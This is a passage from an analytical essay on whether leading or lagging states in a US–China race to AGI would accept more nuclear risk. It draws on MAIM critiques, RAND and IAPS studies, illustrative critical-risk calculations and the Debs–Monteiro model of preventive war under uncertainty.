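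Vagueness about what would trigger an attack may discourage the leader from taking risks, but it gives the laggard's officials much less help in deciding whether the current evidence justifies one.

### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the earliest detailed criticism of MAIM, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They also argued that a threat of sabotage might not deter the rival, since giving up its project would be about as bad for it as losing the project to an attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

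Wildeford and Delaney raise similar doubts. After an attack, the victim could spread its training among many sites, making it harder to disrupt again. Even a cyberattack might risk nuclear retaliation, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left that option open if the attack did enough damage. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

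Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project permanently. A leader that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less alarming methods. The saboteur would not need to admit responsibility, because the aim is to disrupt the project, not to punish its owner. If the leader protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps".

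This is a reasonable answer to the claim that sabotage is useless, but it is worrying for nuclear risk, because a laggard whose first attacks failed would have to give up or try something more violent. The IAPS list of options continues past conventional missile strikes to tactical nuclear strikes and finally to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics across the country and set back AI development by years. IAPS thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. But if Mazarr is right that conventional weapons cannot stop the project, a laggard determined to stop it would face growing pressure to consider nuclear ones.

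Mueller gives two more reasons why a laggard might attack first. A state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's more valuable one, so a threat to retaliate in kind might not deter it. And some attacks take so few resources that even a small chance of success makes them worth trying.

Repeated sabotage could add up to a large risk that no one approved as a whole. Suppose each operation delays the project by a month and has a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Delaying it by a year would take twelve operations, which together carry a risk of about 22 percent. The laggard with moderate fears in the earlier example would reject a single attack that risky, since its limit was 12 percent. But its officials might approve each small operation separately, especially after several had passed without retaliation.

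### How far a frightened government would go

Even a government that expects to be dominated may not act on it. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would break with decades of practice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes would have to change before the breakthrough, and that may take a frightening demonstration.

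The IAPS review, which Delaney also wrote, roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, the review puts the chance at 60 percent that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If China takes such action, the review gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted.

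The first two probabilities together give a 42 percent chance that China both fears losing its power and seriously disrupts American AI. This is high given that Delaney had earlier helped write a sceptical article about MAIM. But the figure includes disruption by cyberattack alone, so it is not an estimate of how likely China is to accept a serious nuclear risk. Delaney also thinks the United States might still suffer serious harm if it used a decisive advantage. For example, American cities would remain in danger if some Chinese missiles survived.

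Russia may have a stronger motive than China because it has little prospect of catching up in AI by its own efforts. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The government most willing to take a nuclear risk over an American breakthrough might therefore be one that was never a serious competitor in AI.

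A frightened laggard could also increase the danger of nuclear war without attacking anyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. Some measures that Fearon thinks would preserve deterrence are also dangerous. One is programming missiles to need no further contact after launch, which he acknowledges is dangerous. Another is hiding nuclear devices in a rival's country, which could cause a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis if the rival found them.

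Fearon may be right that a laggard could keep its deterrent, but doing so could still involve a considerable risk of nuclear war. The laggard's leaders might accept that risk more readily than the risk of launching an attack, because they would see themselves as acting defensively.

### Fast and slow breakthroughs

The speed of a breakthrough affects both how much the laggard has to fear and what it can do. The table simplifies a trade-off that IAPS describes, and the divisions between its rows are approximate.

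| Time from automated AI research to superintelligence | Laggard's chance to notice and respond | Leader's likely advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Very small | Very large |
| Months to a few years | Fairly good | Possibly decisive |
| A decade or more | Very good | Probably limited, because others can follow |

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that MAIM in its original form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. It argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that if recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as a warning, states could agree on an earlier one.

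A laggard also has to notice its rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticises MAIM for depending on information about rival projects that states may not have. Chinese analysts might also misread what they do see. IAPS reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics were wrong, China might not realise it until the American lead was very large.

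The fastest breakthroughs might lead to either an attack much too early or no attack at all. If the laggard expected only a few weeks' warning, it might think its last chance to act would come before there was any clear evidence of danger. It could then attack because of a forecast, perhaps hitting a project that would have failed anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that sudden breakthroughs and poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken escalation. But the leaders whom Rendall and colleagues describe, who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, would be unlikely to start a war over a forecast.

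Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. The laggard would then have time to copy, build up its forces and negotiate, and might never have to choose between fighting and submitting. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would probably not produce a decisive advantage, because other states would see the leader pulling away and could interfere well before it won, and because the technology would tend to spread across borders.

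The laggard is therefore probably most tempted to attack if an intelligence explosion moves at an intermediate speed, so that it is visibly under way but still has months left to run.

### When the laggard's case is strongest

The table uses the formula for critical risk to show how much the main objections matter. It starts with the laggard that fears for its survival and changes one belief at a time. As before, S is 100 and N is 0, and all the numbers are invented.

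| What the laggard believes | D | b | q | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It faces near-total defeat and has a fair chance of preventing it | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Its nuclear forces would still protect its survival | 60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16% |
| It can probably keep up by copying | 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 13% |
| An attack would probably fail | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% |
| All three objections are right | 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1% |

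The leader about to lose its lead had a critical risk of 12 percent. With these numbers, a laggard that accepts any one of the objections would still take at least slightly more risk than that leader. If it accepts any two, its critical risk falls to about 5 percent or less, and the leader would take more risk. The claim that laggards take more risk therefore holds if the laggard accepts either Fearon's argument or Mueller's, but probably not if it accepts both.

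The case is strongest when the laggard can see that the rival's AI is improving itself rapidly, cannot copy the work or run it on enough chips, and does not have time to make its nuclear forces safe. The laggard also needs a way to attack that seems likely to work without provoking full retaliation. An existing war would make an attack easier to contemplate. IAPS notes that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

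Some of these conditions are hard to meet at the same time. The rival's progress has to be slow enough for the laggard to react but too fast for it to keep up. Saboteurs have to be able to reach the project even though it is too well protected for spies to steal. The laggard's nuclear forces have to be strong enough to discourage full retaliation today, yet so vulnerable to future AI that its leaders cannot rely on them for much longer. China could find itself in that position, but probably only for a short time.

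## The case that the leader would take more risk

A laggard that wants to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI has to act before the rival succeeds. After that, the leader has a monopoly to protect. It knows that others are trying to build their own AGI, and it may think it can still stop them by force.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. The MAIM paper focuses mostly on attacks by the state that is behind, and Patell and Guest place its view of how likely preventive conflict is at the high extreme of this literature.

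### How the comparison works

Burdette and Demelash released the working paper in May 2025 and later revised it for RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The revised version keeps the finding but compares "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. Preventive attacks are a broader category, since they include a cyberattack on a rival's data centre even if no war follows.

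They study AGI's political effects, not its technical prospects, and ask what governments would do if rapid progress continued. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four groups of variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The groups are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

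Much of this comes from Levy, whose 2011 article they cite. Treating the strategies separately suits AI, because hacking a data centre and bombing it differ greatly in cost and effect. They think an attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival and believes force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline.

They examine three scenarios of how such pressure might lead to military action and conclude that preserving a monopoly is the more likely motive. The table applies their four groups to the two motives, but its entries are illustrative and not taken from their work.

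| | State without AGI, trying to prevent a monopoly | State with AGI, trying to preserve its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected power shift** | Possibly enormous, but still a forecast | Easier to judge, but may end in equality |
| **Whether force would work** | It must stop a more advanced project without AGI's help | AGI might help it find and disrupt the rival's project |
| **Cost of force** | The victim may soon have AGI to retaliate with | It may expect AGI to limit retaliation |
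| **Whether conflict seems inevitable** | It expects demands from a dominant rival | It expects a stronger rival to reopen old disputes |

The state without AGI may have the stronger motive to risk escalation, but the state with AGI has better evidence and better means. It would take more risk only if these advantages outweighed the difference in motive.

### Why a monopoly might tempt its owner

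A government that has AGI can see what it does. If the system has designed better weapons or sped up the economy, officials no longer have to guess what a rival could do with something similar. Before anyone has AGI, a government that wants to attack must persuade itself that an unfinished system will transform the balance of power, when its own experts may disagree about whether the system will work.

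The leader may also think AGI makes an attack safer. Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that would give a large advantage to whoever had it first. His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that the enemy could not respond with a cyberattack of its own (The Washington Times, 2025). A leader with such a weapon could hope to wreck a rival's AI project and prevent the obvious response.

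But Mitre's example concerns retaliation by cyberattack. A rival that could no longer hack back would still have its missiles. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents can survive AGI. If he is right, the laggard has less reason to fear losing its deterrent, and the leader has less reason to plan on disabling it. Still, a president who heard that AI could "disable retaliation" might assume that this included nuclear retaliation.

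The leader also knows that its advantage will fade. The rival has no AGI to defend its networks or run its air defences today, but it may have one in a year. Lee describes declining states whose plans for a surprise attack stop working once the enemy covers a weakness. The leader could likewise lose its chance to attack with acceptable losses if it waits.

Burdette and Demelash write that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect "durable first-mover advantages". The point about durability is harder to accept for the leading state. A laggard has every reason to fear a durable advantage, but a leading state that believed its own advantage would last would have much less reason to attack, because a rival that reached AGI two years later would stay behind.

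Clark takes the passage to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is "in the lead" and believes the technology is immensely powerful. But the quoted sentence is about belief in AGI and applies to either side. The paper also says leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expect AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and think they can avoid a general war. This also applies to either side, though it sounds more like a frightened state that is behind than one with a monopoly.

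Both sides can have good reason to worry if AGI gives a state a huge advantage over a rival without it but only a small one over a rival that also has it. The laggard would fear what the leader might do while it alone had AGI, and the leader would fear losing that monopoly. The leader would attack only if AGI could spread quickly through its own economy and armed forces, because otherwise the monopoly would end before it was worth much. AGI would also have to be within the rival's reach, or the leader would have nothing to prevent.

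### Attacking more often is not the same as accepting more risk

Burdette and Demelash compare how likely the two kinds of attack are, not how much nuclear risk each attacker would accept. A leader could be more likely to attack and still accept less nuclear risk if it believed its attacks were safer.

In the earlier example, the laggard with moderate fears and the leader about to lose its lead would both accept about a 12 percent risk of nuclear war. Suppose the laggard thinks attacking the leader's data centres would carry a 15 percent risk, while the leader thinks its AI could disable the laggard's project with a risk of only 5 percent. The leader would attack and the laggard wouldn't, even though they are equally willing to risk nuclear war.

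If the leader is wrong and its attack also carries a 15 percent risk, it has taken a greater risk than it would knowingly have accepted. The leader could easily make this mistake, because it would be relying on a new kind of weapon that it had never used against a nuclear power. Its confidence might come from an AI system whose reasoning officials could not check.

AGI can also raise the leader's critical risk by making success more likely. If the leader's chance of stopping the rival rises from 60 to 90 percent, its critical risk rises from 12 to about 16 percent. That is still far below the 51 percent that a laggard fearing for its survival would accept. Burdette and Demelash's finding is therefore compatible with the laggard being the more desperate side, because the laggard might be willing to risk far more but never find an attack that seems likely to work.

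### What the leader would lose by waiting

The United States could lose its monopoly on AGI without being defeated. If China reached AGI later, both countries would have it, and the United States would keep whatever it had gained in the meantime. In the earlier example, the leader valued its present position at 100 and being overtaken at 80. If it thought the rival would only draw level, it might value that outcome at 90, and its critical risk would fall from 12 to about 6 percent.

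IAPS thinks China may expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. A leader whose monopoly ends is in a different position, since it has the same technology as its rival. It might strongly dislike equality, but it could hardly claim that its survival was at stake unless it expected the rival to then pull far ahead.

The leader might have other reasons to fear a second AGI. It might distrust its rival's safety work, which is the concern behind Tan's "saviour premium". In their collection, Kreps and colleagues also ask whether AGI would mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people rather than change the nuclear balance. A government worried about either danger could want to keep its monopoly even if it did not expect to lose a war. Such a government would be harder to reassure, because a promise of peaceful intentions from Beijing would not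 make Chinese AGI any safer from accidents or theft.

Having AGI first could also make a government less afraid of it. If the leader had AGI for a year and its generals found little use for it, as CNAS thinks possible, they would have a weak case for risking war to keep it from China.

### How much time an attack would buy

A laggard might need only a few months to catch up, but a leader trying to preserve a monopoly needs its rival to stay behind for as long as the monopoly matters. The length of the delay is therefore more important to the leader.

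Suppose the leader is certain to lose its monopoly soon if it does nothing. As before, it values its position after that loss at 80 and nuclear war at 0. Each extra year of monopoly is worth 2 points, up to a total of 20, and an attack has a 60 percent chance of working. With these invented numbers, and ignoring any other downsides of attacking, the leader's critical risk is as follows.

| Delay if the attack works | Average gain if there is no nuclear war | Critical risk |
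|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 4.3% |
| 10 years | 12 | 13% |

The leader would take a serious nuclear risk only to delay its rival for a very long time, and bombing data centres seems unlikely to do that if the researchers survive and the designs exist elsewhere. The leader would probably have to attack again whenever the rival rebuilt. It would also have to stop every other state from getting AGI, because its monopoly would end as soon as one did. Russia or a well-funded ally might get AGI while American planners were focused on China.

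A short delay is worth much more if the leader can use it to make its advantage permanent. If one more year were enough, that year would be worth the full 20 points and the critical risk would return to 13 percent. But a leader whose own AI was improving that fast should not normally expect a rival to catch up within the year. The exception is theft, because a leader could be extending its lead in research and still discover that its rival had copied its best model. Bombing could destroy the chips needed to run the copy, though not the copy itself, and officials would feel pressure to act before the rival started using it.

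### Cheaper ways to stay ahead

A leader usually has more options than a laggard. Without attacking anyone, it can withhold the equipment its rival needs and spend more on its own research. In written testimony for a House committee hearing on competition with China, Kyle Chan says that American export controls on advanced chips and a shortage of capital limit Chinese AI laboratories' access to computing power.

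Chan also compares American and Chinese spending. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average. Comparing four companies with one exaggerates the gap between the two countries. Still, an American government that wanted to protect its lead would have many other options to try before it considered missiles.

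In the earlier formula, such measures lower the chance that the rival catches up. If they cut that chance from 90 to 50 percent, the leader's critical risk falls from 12 to about 6 percent. If the leader also expects to end up equal rather than second, the critical risk falls to about 3 percent.

The measures may not last. Chan writes that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI", which leaves room for other kinds of competition. China might find a method that needs fewer chips, or use AI better in factories. If Washington saw export controls failing and had nothing else to fall back on, an attack would look more attractive. But an open attack would end any remaining trade and diplomatic contact, and the leader would lose some of its peaceful means of influence.

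### What leaders believe about AGI

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI is likely to be less revolutionary than people suppose. AGI could make smarter decisions than humans and would certainly make faster ones, but existing political and military realities limit how much a state gains from smarter or faster decisions. If policymakers agree, they should have less reason to race in secret, and preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely.

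But this argument would not calm a government that had rejected it and believed in a wonder weapon. Clark therefore sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AGI may become could help them prepare, but it could also give them a reason to attack.

A RAND exercise provides some evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of sessions in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

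Those procedures might help prevent a bad decision. A president who thought there were only weeks to act could bypass the officials most likely to ask whether the intelligence was right or the target worth hitting. The exercise suggests that a belief in first-mover advantages affects how a government decides, as well as what it prefers. It does not show that real officials would recommend war, since a more aggressive response can mean many things and the participants did not face the consequences.

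RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") finds that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. It predicts danger both before and after AGI emerges. A leader with a monopoly would be less uncertain about the technology, but could still be quite wrong about how close its rival was.

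### A leader overtaken by surprise

A leader might also lose its position before it has a monopoly to defend. The United States is some months ahead of China in frontier AI, so a Chinese AGI would come as a shock in Washington. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report and served on President Obama's national security staff, wants the government to prepare for that possibility.

Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and follows the competition between two states through four phases: both pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and both have it. The boundaries between phases could be unclear if nobody can tell when a system has become AGI.

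Stokes also does not think China is devoted to AGI. It is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding aim the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. The concern is that China could make a sudden breakthrough, perhaps through its progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world.

If one came, Stokes would want the United States to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force. According to the report, as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, a state that had fallen behind could sabotage its rival's systems by "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

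Conventional bombing could destroy the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and the report considers doing this before China has finished building one. But bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have not crossed before. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes as calling it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

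Stokes therefore wants agencies to decide early which sites to hit and with what weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war. At an event after the report came out, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify such an attack.

The reaction was hostile. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be "the height of recklessness" to hit data centres because of how China might use them in future. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Mad Proposal", 2026) reports that Chinese state media likened the idea of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

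WinFuture also reports that Washington would have to be ready to destroy the Chinese infrastructure if a breakthrough seemed near. That goes further than the report's formal recommendation, which is an exercise. The headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is closer to that recommendation.

Hartung and Stokes agree that strikes could start a war, but they seem to differ on whether it is wise to plan for them. An exercise could reveal that there is no good target, or that China would probably retaliate in ways the United States could not accept, and officials would do better to learn this before a crisis. But a finished plan would also make an attack easier to order, because a frightened president would face fewer obstacles if the government had already chosen the targets and defined the evidence that would justify hitting them.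 Chinese officials also cannot be sure that an American war plan is only a precaution.

Hartung's point about future use is harder to answer, because an American president would be guessing at both China's progress and its intentions. If nobody had foreseen the breakthrough, American intelligence would have been wrong about China's progress until very recently, and the president would have little reason to trust its new estimate.

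Surprise could nevertheless raise the risk a leader would accept. Suppose the ordinary leader, shaken by a breakthrough it had thought impossible, values being overtaken at 50 instead of 80. The leader's critical risk rises from 12 to 33 percent. If it also knows so little about the Chinese project that its chance of stopping the project falls from 60 to 30 percent, its critical risk is about 20 percent, still well above the original 12 percent.

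But Stokes's scenario is better evidence that a powerful state can become dangerous when it expects to fall behind than that being ahead makes a state reckless. The report uses the term "laggard state" for the United States in this situation. An American strike while China was still catching up would be an attempt to keep a lead, whereas a strike on a finished Chinese AGI would come from the state that was now behind. The two cases might be only a few weeks apart, and would involve the same technology and the same two governments.

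A United States that had fallen behind could try to catch up without using force. Stokes also recommends that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI, and thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology justifies this. For decades, American intelligence agencies have not been set up to steal technological secrets, so they would need time to prepare. The United States would then be following the leader, as Mueller thinks China might choose to do. If it had far more chips than China, it would be well placed to run whatever it stole.

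Diplomacy may also help a little. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Washington could use such a channel to ask Beijing about a Chinese data centre before acting, though the answers would not prove what was inside.

### Riding out the race

A leader can also prepare to live with the loss of its advantage. Frelinger and Mueller propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* and distinguish it from a plan to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AI develops, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible in a world with advanced AI.

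They want a more resilient AI ecosystem, as well as ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve, since those capabilities could lead to aggression and escalation. If the United States expected to be able to cope with Chinese AGI, it would not have to destroy the project at the last moment. If that expectation raises the value of being overtaken from 80 to 90 in the critical-risk formula, the ordinary leader's critical risk falls from 12 to about 6 percent, much as it did when the leader expected equality.

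Burdette and Demelash also recommend resilience, to make preventive attacks harder. If AGI depends on enormous data centres, they suggest building them "dispersed, hardened, and redundant" so that a few hits cannot stop development. Doing this in the United States would mainly discourage an attack by China. But they find that a leader defending a monopoly is the more likely attacker, and discouraging an American leader would mean hardening Chinese data centres, which Washington has no obvious reason to help with. Rideout's plan to counter AI-enabled military capabilities is more useful here, because it addresses the leader's own reasons for attacking.

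Mazarr would do more to reassure the rival, with an approach based on "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience" instead of threats of preventive war. The difference matters because Rideout, as described, does not stop the race. If the United States felt safe but kept pushing towards AGI, it would be less likely to attack China, but China could have as much reason as before to fear how the United States would use AGI.

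Some preparations might even increase that fear. Defences against AI-guided drones or cyberattacks would help the United States live with a stronger China. Defences that could also stop Chinese missiles would make American leaders expect less damage from a nuclear war. If the value they placed on such a war rose from 0 to 40 while the value of being overtaken rose to 90, their critical risk would be almost 10 percent, and they would lose most of the caution gained from Rideout. Chinese leaders would see their deterrent weaken and have a new reason to act early.

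## What changes when neither side knows who is ahead

In the calculations so far, every government knew whether it was ahead or behind. Real governments may not know, because American and Chinese officials see only part of each other's AI programmes, and even a developer can be unsure what its newest model will be able to do.

Both sides may be uncertain about who leads now, how large the lead is, how soon a breakthrough will come, and how much power it will bring. Each of these uncertainties affects the two sides differently.

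| What is uncertain | Effect on the leader | Effect on the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads now | It takes more risk if it suspects that it is really behind. | It takes less risk if it thinks it may really be ahead. |
| How large the lead is | It takes more risk if the lead looks small, because its rival may soon catch up. | It takes more risk if the lead looks too large to close. |
| How soon a breakthrough will come | It takes less risk if the breakthrough is near and it expects to get there first. | It takes more risk if the breakthrough is near, because it has no time to catch up or protect its forces. |
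| How much power it will bring | It takes more risk if the answer is a great deal, because second place would be worse. | It takes more risk for the same reason, and usually has more to lose. |

Suppose a government thinks it is equally likely to be the leader about to lose its lead or the laggard that fears for its survival. Averaging the payoffs from those two earlier examples gives a critical risk of about 26 percent, between the leader's 12 percent and the laggard's 51 percent. Doubt about who is ahead therefore makes this leader willing to accept more risk and this laggard less.

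Doubt about how much power AGI will bring can also make a laggard less willing to risk escalation. A laggard might see equal chances that AGI would let its rival dominate it (a D of 10) and that AGI would change very little (a D of 95). If its other values match those of the laggard with moderate fears, it will accept a risk of about 11 percent, almost the same as that laggard. A government that appears to have moderate fears may therefore be one that is afraid of being dominated but doubts forecasts of how powerful AGI will be.

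If a government must choose once between striking and waiting, the risk it will accept depends only on the averages of its estimates, not on how sure it is of them. Doubt matters more when the government can wait and learn, since it may discover that it has nothing to fear.

### Why the lead is hard to measure

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, did this for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They bought satellite images and used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to work out how much heat it could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Coloured ghosts around the fans in one image showed that they were turning. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales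 to work out what was probably in the racks.

They estimate that Horinger has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times their central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect a similar gap in chip production, with Huawei producing roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

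The United States is clearly ahead in chips, but a count of Chinese data centres misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

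Even a perfect count of chips might not show who has the better AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released data that AI companies usually keep secret. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had tended to assume.

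That number makes Horinger look more important. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the site's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. China would still need to know Anthropic's methods. Kaplan also thinks computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as the final training run. But an American analyst could no longer conclude that a Chinese data centre was too small to build a frontier model.

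The forum user backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters. Another user replies that Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have needed more.

Rivals also cannot test each other's unreleased models. Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* ("Anthropic makes a rare release of its loss curves", 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes Kaplan's data on three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's internal version of a broad index of AI ability, its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and the November model scores 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is wider than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also has an internal model that is stronger than its public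 ones. A Chinese laboratory that compared itself only with public American models would underestimate how far behind it was, and American officials have the same difficulty with unreleased Chinese models.

The developers themselves have trouble turning such data into a single measure of progress. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), yet Jiqizhixin reports that o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137). The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture because it happens later in training, when a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task.

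The two measures also show different rates of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. According to Jiqizhixin, METR found no comparable acceleration in the broader index. A foreign intelligence service that stole the loss figures might expect a breakthrough much sooner than one that stole the test scores.

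Another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Access to a company's secrets does not remove the difficulty. METR saw confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

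The American lead over China in AI is usually measured in months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts it at three to six months, growing to nine as Washington and American companies cut off the smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented outside China, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) that Chinese developers relied on.

The future gap between American and Chinese AI depends partly on how much of China's progress came from distillation. If most of it did, Chinese laboratories may fall back once American companies block the practice, which gives Beijing reason to expect decline. If distillation contributed only a little, the gap may stay small, and Washington has more reason to worry.

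### Attacking without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how doubt about a rival's programme can lead to a preventive war. It points out that most large, rapid power shifts come from a state's decision to invest in military power, whereas Fearon's and Powell's models treat shifts as something that happens on its own, like population growth. A state that expects an attack if it invests may decide not to invest.

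In a simplified version of their game, with invented numbers, a state can give up 2 points of value to build a new capability. If nobody stops it, the state will gain 20 points and its rival will lose 20. The rival can prevent this shift by attacking first, but then each side loses 5 points.

If the rival can see the state's investment, it would attack any such project, because it loses 5 points by attacking and 20 by allowing the project to succeed. The state knows this and does not invest. If the capability would shift only 3 points, the rival would rather accept it than attack. Neither case leads to war, so a visible investment does not cause a preventive war between rational states.

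Now suppose the rival detects a project only half the time. If it attacks only when it has evidence, the state gains by investing, since an even chance of winning 20 outweighs the cost of 2 and an even chance of losing 5. But a rival that expects the state to invest will attack even without evidence. If an attack is certain, the state has no reason to invest, and if the state doesn't invest, the rival has no reason to attack. No fixed plan works for either side, so each has to act unpredictably.

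With these numbers, the state invests 40 percent of the time. A rival that finds no evidence still sees a 25 percent chance of a hidden project. Attacking and waiting are then equally bad for the rival, and it attacks about 73 percent of the time. Three-quarters of these attacks hit a state that is not building anything.

Debs and Monteiro find that mistaken attacks of this kind are more likely when preventive war is more effective. In the example, if the rival's losses from war were only 2, it would be willing to attack on a 10 percent suspicion, and nine out of ten attacks without evidence would be mistakes. Detecting at least 72 percent of projects is enough to prevent these mistakes, because the state then no longer gains by cheating and the rival can trust an absence of evidence.

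### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq. The United States feared that Iraq was secretly building weapons of mass destruction but had no conclusive evidence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders think such weapons would be more dangerous than they had believed, and the United States was so much stronger than Iraq that they expected to lose little in a war. An attack seems worthwhile on weaker suspicion when a state fears a larger shift in power or expects to lose less in a war.

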